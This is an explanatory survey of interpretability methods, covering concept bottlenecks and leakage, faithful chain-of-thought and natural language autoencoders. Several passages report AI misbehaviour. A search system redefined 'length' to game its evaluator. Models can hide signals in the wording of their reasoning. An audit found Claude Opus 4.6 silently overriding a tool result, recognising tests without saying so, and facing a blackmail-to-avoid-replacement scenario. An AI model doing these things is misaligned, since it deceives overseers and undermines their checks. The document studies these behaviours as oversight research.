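Numerical constants cause trouble even in a single line. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a scheduling program that gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

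1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

The signs show that AO, which rises with the number of available operations, favours this choice, and that ST, which rises with the variation in their duration, counts against it. But a reader needs all five values to know what the program will do, and the formula doesn't show why the last constant is 1.84 rather than 1.5. The researchers regard their programs as more interpretable than neural networks, but leave studies with human subjects to future work.

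Each decision in a deeply nested program may be easy to follow even when the whole policy is not. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 end points. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so a person could trace any one move through at most 16 questions. The same person would struggle to keep the rules for all 385 end points in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such trees explainable, because people can always find the rules behind an action, but not interpretable, because people can't do the computations themselves.

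Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. But simpler programs can be less accurate. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) compares two programs that detect when a mouse is sniffing. The one with two levels of nesting was simple but scored poorly. The one with eight levels performed about as well as a neural network but was harder to interpret.

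A program may also depend on inputs that nobody can trace. VIPER's Pong tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed, and the racing program received sensor readings, so neither had to interpret an image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that more recent game-playing systems often use a neural network to find the objects on the screen. If the warehouse vehicle used a camera and a neural network to tell whether the charger was free, the network might classify an empty charger as occupied. An engineer could trace the vehicle's decision back to that error but would need other methods to find out why the network made it.

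### Programs stored as vectors

Searching for a program by editing its text is difficult because a small edit can completely change what the program does. LEAPS, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead learns to convert programs into vectors and back, then searches for a vector whose decoded program earns a high reward. People can't easily follow the search, but it ends with a written program whose decisions they can trace.

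Bonnet and Macfarlane's Latent Program Network, described in *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), represents a program as a vector of 256 numbers instead of written code. It computes the vector from a few examples of a puzzle's inputs and outputs, then adjusts it until a neural decoder reproduces those examples. The decoder then uses the adjusted vector to solve a new input. On ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles, this adjustment doubled the system's accuracy on puzzles unlike those in its training data, but required about 10,000 times as much computation.

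The researchers call the vector a program, but it has no lines of code to log. To learn why the system coloured a square blue, someone would have to examine its hidden states with probes and interventions, as with the recursive puzzle solvers.

### How closely a distilled program matches its network

A trace of a distilled program accurately describes the program's decisions, but it may not describe those of the original network. In simplified Pong, the distilled tree could miss a ball near the edge when the network did not. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have. Bastani and colleagues also had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Letting a distilled program make the decisions is more reliable than using it to explain the network.

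Replacing a neural network with a compact program can reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree, which had 9,757 nodes, scored 4,014, about 4 per cent below the network's 4,189. Verma and colleagues' racing program was 13 per cent slower than the neural driver on an easy track and 45 per cent slower on a harder one. But it finished on all four tracks that neither had seen in training, while the neural driver crashed on every one. When two important sensors each failed half the time on the easy track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the neural driver drove 21. Matching the network more closely might have made the program worse in these last two tests.

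Editing a program can also make up for what distillation loses. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) describes a decision tree distilled from a neural scheduler and then tuned to handle unusual cases. The tree outperformed the best neural scheduler, especially on large jobs. The researchers used existing scheduling rules to find better schedules for the unusual cases, so the quality of those rules may limit the improvement.

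### Do people use simple models well?

Researchers can test whether a readable model helps people, although Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and consider their programs readable by construction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether their workings were visible.

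Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. A person can know how to compute a prediction without knowing whether to trust it. For example, a loan officer might apply a two-input formula by hand and still not know whether its prediction about a particular applicant is right.

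These experiments tested how people use predictions, so they don't show whether readable code helps engineers repair a controller. The corrected Pong tree and the tuned scheduler suggest it can.

### Why the search selected a program

Tracing the warehouse vehicle's decision shows that it went to a shelf because the charger was occupied, but not why the battery threshold is 20. A search may have tested 10, 20 and 30 in a simulated warehouse with one charger and selected 20 because it led to the most deliveries. If the real warehouse later has five chargers, 20 may no longer be a good threshold, but a reader couldn't tell that from the program.

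In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied how programs are selected, using records of 121 searches by systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in their search, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. The details of a selected program may therefore depend a good deal on chance.

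The most common type of edit to the programs only adjusted numbers, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. Of 15 programs taken from the middle of a mathematical search, 13 matched or beat the best score of the entire search after automatic tuning of their constants alone. About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during a typical search were identical to lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. A line's presence in the final program is therefore weak evidence that it does something useful.

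A program can also score well because of a flaw in the evaluator. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A careful reader of the code could catch this, but would find it harder to notice that a program has adapted too closely to its test cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored solutions to programming-contest problems on private tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems.

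They could investigate all this because they had kept the programs, prompts and scores from each search. An engineer who finds the constant 48.79 in a racing controller can test what happens at 40 or 60, but without such records can't tell whether the search rejected those values or never tried them.

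## Can a bottleneck force a decision through something readable?

The warehouse controller bases its decisions on named quantities, such as the battery level. Developers can build a neural network to work similarly by making every decision pass through a set of readable variables.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A set of readable variables c is a causal bottleneck for a decision y if, given c, the input x makes no further difference to y:

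P(y | c, x) = P(y | c)

Suppose Ana's bank rebuilds its loan model in two parts. One network turns each application into three yes-or-no values: repayments above 40 per cent of income, a missed payment in the past two years, and a steady job. A second network uses only those values to approve or reject the loan. Two applicants with the same three values must get the same decision, wherever they live. The postcode could still matter if the first network used it to guess whether Ana's job was steady. An engineer who edited the postcode would then see that value change, but the bottleneck doesn't show how the first network computed it.

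A side explanation, like the bank's original letter to Ana, offers no such guarantee. If a single network produced the three values and the decision separately from the same hidden state, changing a reported value would not change the decision. In a mixed design, the second network receives both the three values and the full application, so changing a value may change the decision, but so may changing anything else in the application.

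### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that first predict named concepts and then decide from those predictions alone. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trained the units to match labels supplied by people. When they trained both parts together, the loss was

L = L(decision) + λ · Σ L(concept j)

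where λ sets how much the concepts count.

On knee x-rays, the network predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, it got 19.9 per cent wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. A network that predicted the attributes alongside the species got the fewest wrong, 16.2 per cent, but correcting its attributes can't change its choice of species.

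In a bottleneck, a person can correct a concept and get a new decision. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per x-ray with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They took the true values from the dataset, so no radiologist had to spot the mistakes. They also warn that such a correction changes only the model's estimate of the concept, not the patient's condition. Correcting the estimate to show that a knee is swollen may make the model's arthritis grade more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

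Correcting the model with the true concepts made the x-ray grades slightly worse when λ was set very low, because the units no longer matched the concepts well.

### Concepts inside language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For each of four classification tasks, ChatGPT proposed between 208 and 476 concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A second model scored how well each training text matched each concept. The classifier learned to predict these scores and used a weighted sum of them to classify the text. Its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's on all four tasks, and slightly higher on two.

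That result depends on a correction to the training scores. Without it, the classifier was 0.9 to 5.0 points worse than the ordinary model. The correction sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's correct one. A favourable review that complains about the prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". This trains the units partly to indicate the correct class, so some of the recovered accuracy may not come from the named concepts.

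A test on restaurant reviews suggests that the units' names are still roughly right. When Sun and colleagues deleted the "overpriced" unit, the model's classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79 per cent of those reviews complained about prices.

Writing text is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose its next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unreadable units beside the concepts. To keep the model from ignoring the concepts, they trained a classifier to predict them from the unreadable layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier fail. With this extra training, turning up a news topic such as sport produced text on that topic 85 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent. But the model had only four topics for news, so the unreadable layer must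 have supplied most of the information used to choose each word. Readers can therefore use the concepts to steer such a model, but not to trace how it produced a particular sentence.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that most of these methods place their concepts in a single stage near the output, and instead puts concept bottlenecks at several layers. This could show more of the computation, but each layer would need checking, because in all these models a concept can carry information its name doesn't suggest.

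### What the second decimal can carry

A classifier that has to tell robins from sparrows might have only one concept, "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept itself can't distinguish them. But the first network could output 0.81 for every sparrow and 0.83 for every robin, and the second network could answer "robin" whenever the value is above 0.82, which would make the classifier always right. A display with one decimal place would show 0.8 for every bird, and every bird does have wings, so the concept would look unchanged and correct.

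Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the concept as yes or no, ĉ is the number the network passes on, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer in bits. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird has wings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the exact number leaves none. The concept leaks 1 bit, which is the whole answer.

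Joint training rewards this code. The concept loss for wings is −ln(0.83) = 0.19 for a robin and −ln(0.81) = 0.21 for a sparrow, so the code adds almost nothing to that loss. It also reduces the loss on the species from ln 2 = 0.69 to nearly zero. But if a person confirms that a sparrow has wings and sets the value to 1, the classifier outputs "robin", so an accurate correction causes an error.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's concept predictions can leak other information even if the network never sees the answers while it learns the concepts. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every image. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted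 probabilities. It would have scored 50 per cent if the probabilities contained no other information, but it scored 69. The probabilities depend on how far each image lies from the boundary of the concept, so they also contain other information about the image.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it recognise men. The paper's test for leakage resembles the one with the digits. It compares how well a classifier predicts the answer from the least relevant concepts when given the model's numbers for them and when given the true values. A large gap means that the model's numbers contain information beyond the concepts.

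### Hard concepts and spare capacity

The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. With these hard concepts, 0.81 and 0.83 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer encode "robin". In toy tasks where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that hard concepts brought accuracy back down to nearly 50 per cent, as they should.

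Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in accuracy on bird photographs and hospital records. For the hospital records, the model predicts a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". They counted a set of predicted concepts as correct only if every concept in it was correct.

| What the second network receives | Birds: concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: concepts right | Hospital: score right |
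|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the model almost never got all of a bird's attributes right but identified the species correctly as often as the other models did. Its accuracy gave no indication that its explanations were nearly worthless.

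Hard concepts scored 3.2 points lower on birds than the first row. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of this loss by predicting the concepts one after another, so that the network can use a prediction that an animal has fur to predict that it has no scales. By their timings, this made training take about five times as long on the birds and seven times as long on the hospital records.

These two datasets flatter hard concepts because their concepts contain everything needed for the answer. When important concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck has to lose accuracy. Havasi and colleagues express this with a completeness score,

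C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the information the concepts give about the right answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together. If the concepts supply 1.5 bits and the two together supply 2, C is 0.75. The score concerns the right answer, whereas the bottleneck condition concerns the model's own decision. A strict bottleneck can satisfy that condition with a C of 0.2 and simply be wrong a lot.

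Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding spare units for the missing information doesn't reliably keep that information out of the named units. They built a task that depended on three independent concepts and named only two. The two named units carried enough information about the third concept for almost perfect predictions. When the researchers added a free unit, it didn't reliably represent the missing concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the named ones. Havasi and colleagues had more success with spare units that also output only yes or no. Corrections to the named concepts still worked, and the researchers could average out the spare units to see how much the decision had relied on them. But the spare units had no names, so a decision that uses them is only partly readable.

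Hard concepts can leak information too. Ten yes-or-no values can form 1,024 patterns, which a model could use as a code even if the concepts themselves are irrelevant. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured a good deal of information about the images, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses the same problem.

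### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a model that is much less accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage named the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3 per cent.

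He kept the second model correctable by also training it to predict the species when all the named concepts are set to their true values. Corrections raised accuracy with this extra training but barely helped such models without it. For each species, the five units with the largest weights in the second model included, on average, 4.3 of the top five in the model with little leakage. Two copies of the low-leakage model, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5.

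This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that its concepts explain its decisions. The unnamed units can together outweigh the named concepts even if none of them reaches the top five. For example, five named concepts with weights of 1 add up to 5, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The 26-point gain in accuracy must come from information that the named concepts didn't supply.

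Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck, because its concepts fully determine the model's answer even if they are too few to identify the bird in the picture. An overseer who wants accurate advice with a partial explanation should probably prefer the leaky model. But Ana's complaint is that her postcode counted against her, and the leaky model's 500 unnamed units could conceal that.

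### Programs as the bottleneck

Text can hold far more than a list of concepts. One way to make it a bottleneck is to have a language model write a program and an ordinary computer run it, so that the answer depends only on the program and not on anything else in the model. Lyu and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called Faithful CoT. For Carmen's puzzles, the model might write `10 * 3 + 5 * 8`, and the computer would return 70.

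*Logic-LM* (2023) does the same for logic problems, using a solver that draws conclusions from formal statements. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) explains that such a solver tests a claim by adding it to the facts and checking for a contradiction, then does the same with the claim's opposite. Suppose the facts are that Alex is a grimpus and that every grimpus is a rorpus. Adding "Alex is not a rorpus" leads to a contradiction, so Alex must be a rorpus. If neither the claim nor its opposite contradicted the facts, the facts would not be enough to answer the question.

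*Logic-LM* calls this reasoning faithful provided that the model has translated the problem correctly. In one sense, it is faithful even when the translation is wrong. If the model mixes up the numbers and writes `10 * 8 + 5 * 3`, the computer returns 95, and the program still shows exactly how it got 95. A reader can find the mistake by reading the program, which isn't possible with a latent token.

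But the program shows only what happened after the model wrote it. Translation errors are common enough that *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* adds a fallback for them. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model gets the error messages back and rewrites its code until it runs. This catches code that crashes, but it would miss the program that returns 95, which runs without errors. *SymbolLKG* describes its output as a rigorous proof. That proof applies only to the problem as the model translated it.

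The model could also solve the puzzle internally and write `print(70)`. That program would satisfy the definition of a bottleneck, because the answer depends on it completely, but it would contain no reasoning. A model deciding on a loan could likewise write `print("refuse")`.

### Answering from the text alone

Many questions don't translate into code. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, use ordinary language instead. Their model reads the question and writes a chain of thought. The researchers then delete the question, and the same model has to answer from the chain alone. In training, the reward for a chain is

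R = ln P(answer | chain) − ln P′(answer | chain′)

where P is the trained model's probability for the correct answer, and P′ and chain′ come from an untrained copy. If the new chain gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the old one gave it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Before training, when Llama 3.1 8B was asked to add a long list of numbers, it copied out the list and gave a wrong total. After training, it added one number at a time and wrote down each running total, and its answer now depended on those totals.

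A 2026 revision of the paper compares this method with similar training in which the model can still see the question when it answers:

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Long additions | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

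The bottleneck lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of that drop comes from two tests. It lowers scores by 13.2 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and doesn't lower them on long additions.

Viteri and colleagues also damaged the chains, for example by deleting parts of them or changing characters. This lowered the probability of the right answer more in models given only the chain than in models that were also given the question, as expected if the chain-only models rely more on the chain.

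### Dependence without ordinary meaning

The text may still not mean what it appears to mean. Suppose the bank's model writes "First, repayments are 45 per cent of income" when it is going to refuse someone because of their postcode, and "To begin with, repayments are 45 per cent of income" when it is going to approve. The second step receives only this text and decides from the opening words. The decision depends entirely on the text, as the bottleneck requires, but Ana reads only a sentence about her debts. As in the robin code, the text carries a hidden signal, here in the choice of opening words instead of the second decimal.

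Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hide information in this way, but think it unlikely in practice. They penalised chains that strayed too far from what the model would have written before training, and they expect plain language to be easier to learn than a secret code. They also gave Llama's chains to Mistral, Phi and even the much older GPT-2, which could not have learned a code from Llama. The chains still helped all three models predict the answers.

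This makes an elaborate private code unlikely, but it doesn't show that the written steps produced the answer. Three lines of nonsense followed by "so the total is 70" would also help GPT-2. Rewording would be a useful further test. If another model rewrote Ana's sentence without changing its meaning and the refusal became an approval, the decision must have depended on something in the wording other than its meaning.

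The researchers also argue that limited serial depth keeps a model from solving a hard problem before it starts to write. That argument weakens as models such as GPT-6 Astra do more without writing. Viteri and colleagues claim only that their chains are informative, meaning sufficient for the answer, not that the chains record the model's whole internal process.

### Codes inside the network

Bottlenecks can also go inside a network. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave parts of each layer a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors, or codes, learned in training. The network compares its current vector with every code, picks the k most similar in direction, and passes on their sum instead of the original. Suppose the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (2, 5) both point more towards the second code, so the network replaces both with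 (0, 1) and loses the difference between them. One choice from 10,000 codes conveys at most about 13 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues first trained small networks on sequences that followed the rules of an invented machine with 100 states. Individual codes came to represent individual states. When such a code was active, the network was in the corresponding state 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's made the network's next prediction almost the same as if it had been in the second state. This is causal evidence that the codes affect the network's predictions, which vocabulary projections don't provide.

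The version they examined was also the least accurate. It used one code at a time throughout the network, and only 63.7 per cent of its moves obeyed the machine's rules, compared with 96.8 per cent without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.8 per cent, but a reader would have to interpret 128 codes at every point.

On Wikipedia articles, a 410-million-parameter language model with eight codes per attention head correctly predicted 46.7 per cent of next tokens, compared with 50.5 per cent without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did as well as the codebook model, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as using a model three-fifths smaller. The codebooks in this version covered only the attention heads, and other components still passed on unrestricted vectors.

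Nobody assigns meanings to the codes, so researchers have to guess what each one stands for from the texts that activate it. Until they do, a log entry such as "code 2543" is easy to record but can't be interpreted. The same applies to language models that reason in invented symbols. *Token Assorted* replaces the first steps of a written solution with learned codes, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) has a model reason in abstract tokens taken from a fixed list. Both methods shorten the reasoning. An overseer can count and compare the symbols more easily than continuous vectors, but can't read them.

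### Alternating between vectors and words

Other designs keep some of the reasoning in words. *HybridCoT* leaves the mathematical operations as text and compresses the rest into latent tokens. According to *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026), HybridCoT writes each block out in full before compressing it, so a developer could save the complete text. The 2026 paper's own system, VITAL, writes out only selected tokens within each step and never puts the rest into words.

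The reported losses in accuracy are small, though most of the reports come from the methods' developers. *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to switch between words and vectors, and claims that the model needs far fewer tokens in mathematics with the same or better accuracy. According to *SwiReasoning*, purely latent reasoning can lower accuracy in models not specially trained for it, which is a reason to keep some words.

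These systems may leave out of their text steps that an overseer needs to read. *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens* starts by turning the most predictable steps into vectors. If a bank's model always refuses applicants from one postcode, that step is highly predictable, so it could be among the first to disappear from the text.

The written parts aren't a bottleneck either, because the model can still use the latent tokens in every later step. In Carmen's problem, a mixed system might write 30, compute the 40 in a latent token and then write 70. A reader who sees only 30 and 70 can't tell where the other 40 minutes came from. To make the text a bottleneck, developers would have to delete the hidden states at each written checkpoint and have the model continue from the words alone, much as Viteri and colleagues delete the question.

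*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system for multi-step tasks with tools, HybridAgent, carries its latent thoughts from one turn to the next, so a vector from the first turn can influence an action in the tenth. The developers display each latent step as "pseudo-text" for inspection and report that it fits the surrounding words and actions. But the model continues from the vector, not the pseudo-text, so the pseudo-text is a side explanation, like the sentences that natural language autoencoders produce from hidden states.

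## Can a model put its silent reasoning into words?

HybridAgent's pseudo-text is one of several attempts to put a model's vector computations into words. An overseer can rely on such text only if it depends on the vectors and describes them correctly.

### Two early attempts

*Translating Neuralese* (2017) studies artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. Its method matches each vector to the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs. Suppose two self-driving cars approach a junction where neither can see the other. After receiving a certain vector, the second car assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first car going straight on, 0.1 to it turning and 0.1 to it waiting. A person who heard "I'm going through" would assign 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person who heard "after you" would assign 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The KL divergence, used earlier for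 patching, between the car's beliefs and the person's is 0.04 for "I'm going through" and 1.46 for "after you", so "I'm going through" is the better translation.

Researchers can check such a translation by looking at what the receiver does next. But this kind of translation is hard to apply to reasoning inside a single model, because a hidden state has no separate receiver whose beliefs could be compared with a person's.

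For *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They then trained a translation network to turn a game situation and an action into a sentence explaining the action. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, the researchers used the players' comments to build a grammar that generated synthetic training sentences. In one experiment, 53 participants watched videos of three agents that explained their moves in different styles, and found the generated rationales satisfying.

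The rationales give no evidence about what caused the move, though they are easy to accept because they resemble what a person in the frog's position would say. In the follow-up study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the generator receives the game board, the frog's position, its last action and the number of lives left. None of these inputs comes from inside the network that chose the move. If one agent jumped left to avoid a lorry and another jumped left because it had memorised a route, the generator would produce the same rationale for both. One version of the generator receives the whole board when the agent needs only part of it, so it could cite a lorry that played no part in the agent's decision.

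### Asking questions about a hidden state

Later methods give a language model the hidden state itself. In the simplest, Patchscopes, researchers copy a hidden state from the target model into a second model, called a verbaliser, while the verbaliser processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser then finishes the sentence. It needs no extra training if it is a copy of the target.

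LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the verbaliser to answer questions. The researchers use conversations in which an instruction fixes some property of the model's replies, so they know the right answers. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbaliser receives hidden states from the conversation, along with a question about how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant uses paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

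Karvonen and colleagues extended this in 2025 with activation oracles ("activation" is another word for a hidden state). The oracles first learn to take a hidden state from ordinary text and reproduce the words that came before it, and then learn to answer questions. Researchers have tested oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word, and found that the oracles help auditors discover it. The answer in such tests is known only because someone planted the secret.

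Oracles also invent answers. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle trained at Anthropic made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, though less when they receive more hidden states, and that asking several times gives some idea of how uncertain an answer is. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asked whether Ana's postcode counted against her, an oracle could reply "yes" because that sounds likely, without using the hidden state.

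### Is the answer in the state or in the verbaliser?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers reveal anything that a reader couldn't get from the prompt. They began with an evaluation from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbaliser trained on LatentQA averaged 64 per cent, and so did the same model without any hidden states, given only the original text and the question. Ministral 8B scored higher with the text alone, at 68 per cent against 61 for the verbaliser.

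They also trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states, then had a model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 79 per cent on currencies, the same as the verbaliser. A verbaliser could therefore pass this evaluation by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people to the target model but not to the verbaliser. The verbaliser named the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time when the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, but only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. When the names and facts were both pure fantasy, it scored zero on all six kinds of question, although the target had learned the answers.

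The researchers then taught the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not the target. The verbaliser answered 12 to 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain part of this score. When both models were taught the facts, the verbaliser scored between 15 and 33 per cent. A linear probe on the same hidden states scored only 18 to 38 per cent, which suggests that the facts were hard to read from those states by any method. The failures may therefore not be due entirely to the verbaliser, but its successes on ordinary facts are still poor evidence that it reads the target's knowledge.

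### Turning a state into text and back

Natural language autoencoders need no questions and no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one hidden state in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and has to produce the original hidden state. Training reduces

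error = average of |h − R(text)|²

where h is the hidden state, scaled to a length of 1, and R(text) is the reconstruction. Suppose h is (0.8, 0.6). If one text leads the reconstructor to (0.6, 0.8), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If another leads it to (0, 1), the error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts like the first one, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to come closer to h from whatever text it gets.

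The researchers report the fraction of variance explained. They divide the autoencoder's error by the error of always guessing the average hidden state, then subtract the result from 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.40 and the autoencoder's error were 0.12, the fraction would be 0.7. For three Claude models, the trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbaliser to write such lists from the hidden states. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept it from drifting too far from that style. The warm start alone gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4.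 Because of the warm start, another model's guesses about what language models think also shaped the kind of text the verbaliser writes.

The method takes a lot of computation because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the computation by averaging the hidden states of neighbouring positions and describing the average. This worked well for detecting invented facts, which span a whole passage, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the passage. It worked badly for detecting secret words, which showed up mainly at one position.

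### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions included "Russian" at positions well before the answer, and before any obvious clue in the prompt, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

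In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. A separate method for tracing influence between internal features supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the position of the misreported answer, so the researchers took this to mean that the model registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

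The audit's main finding was that Opus could recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each response and had the verbaliser describe them. They counted a response as showing recognition if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses showed recognition by this measure. In seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its output. It did so in more than 5 per cent of responses in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

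The measure flags a response if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes it very sensitive to false alarms. If 1 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of each other, the measure would flag about 39 per cent of all responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The coding sessions suggest that the real rate of false alarms is far lower, at least on ordinary work. The measure can also miss cases where the model recognises a test. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less recognition than the model's own writing contained, because 50 positions covered only a small part of a very long response.

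The researchers therefore look at how the measure changes rather than at its absolute level. It rose when they shifted the model's hidden states towards "this is a test" and fell when they shifted them the other way. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state which only registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond the same way. The grading supports their objection, because it counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a set of programming problems) as recognition, although a model can recognise the format of a question without concluding that someone is testing it.

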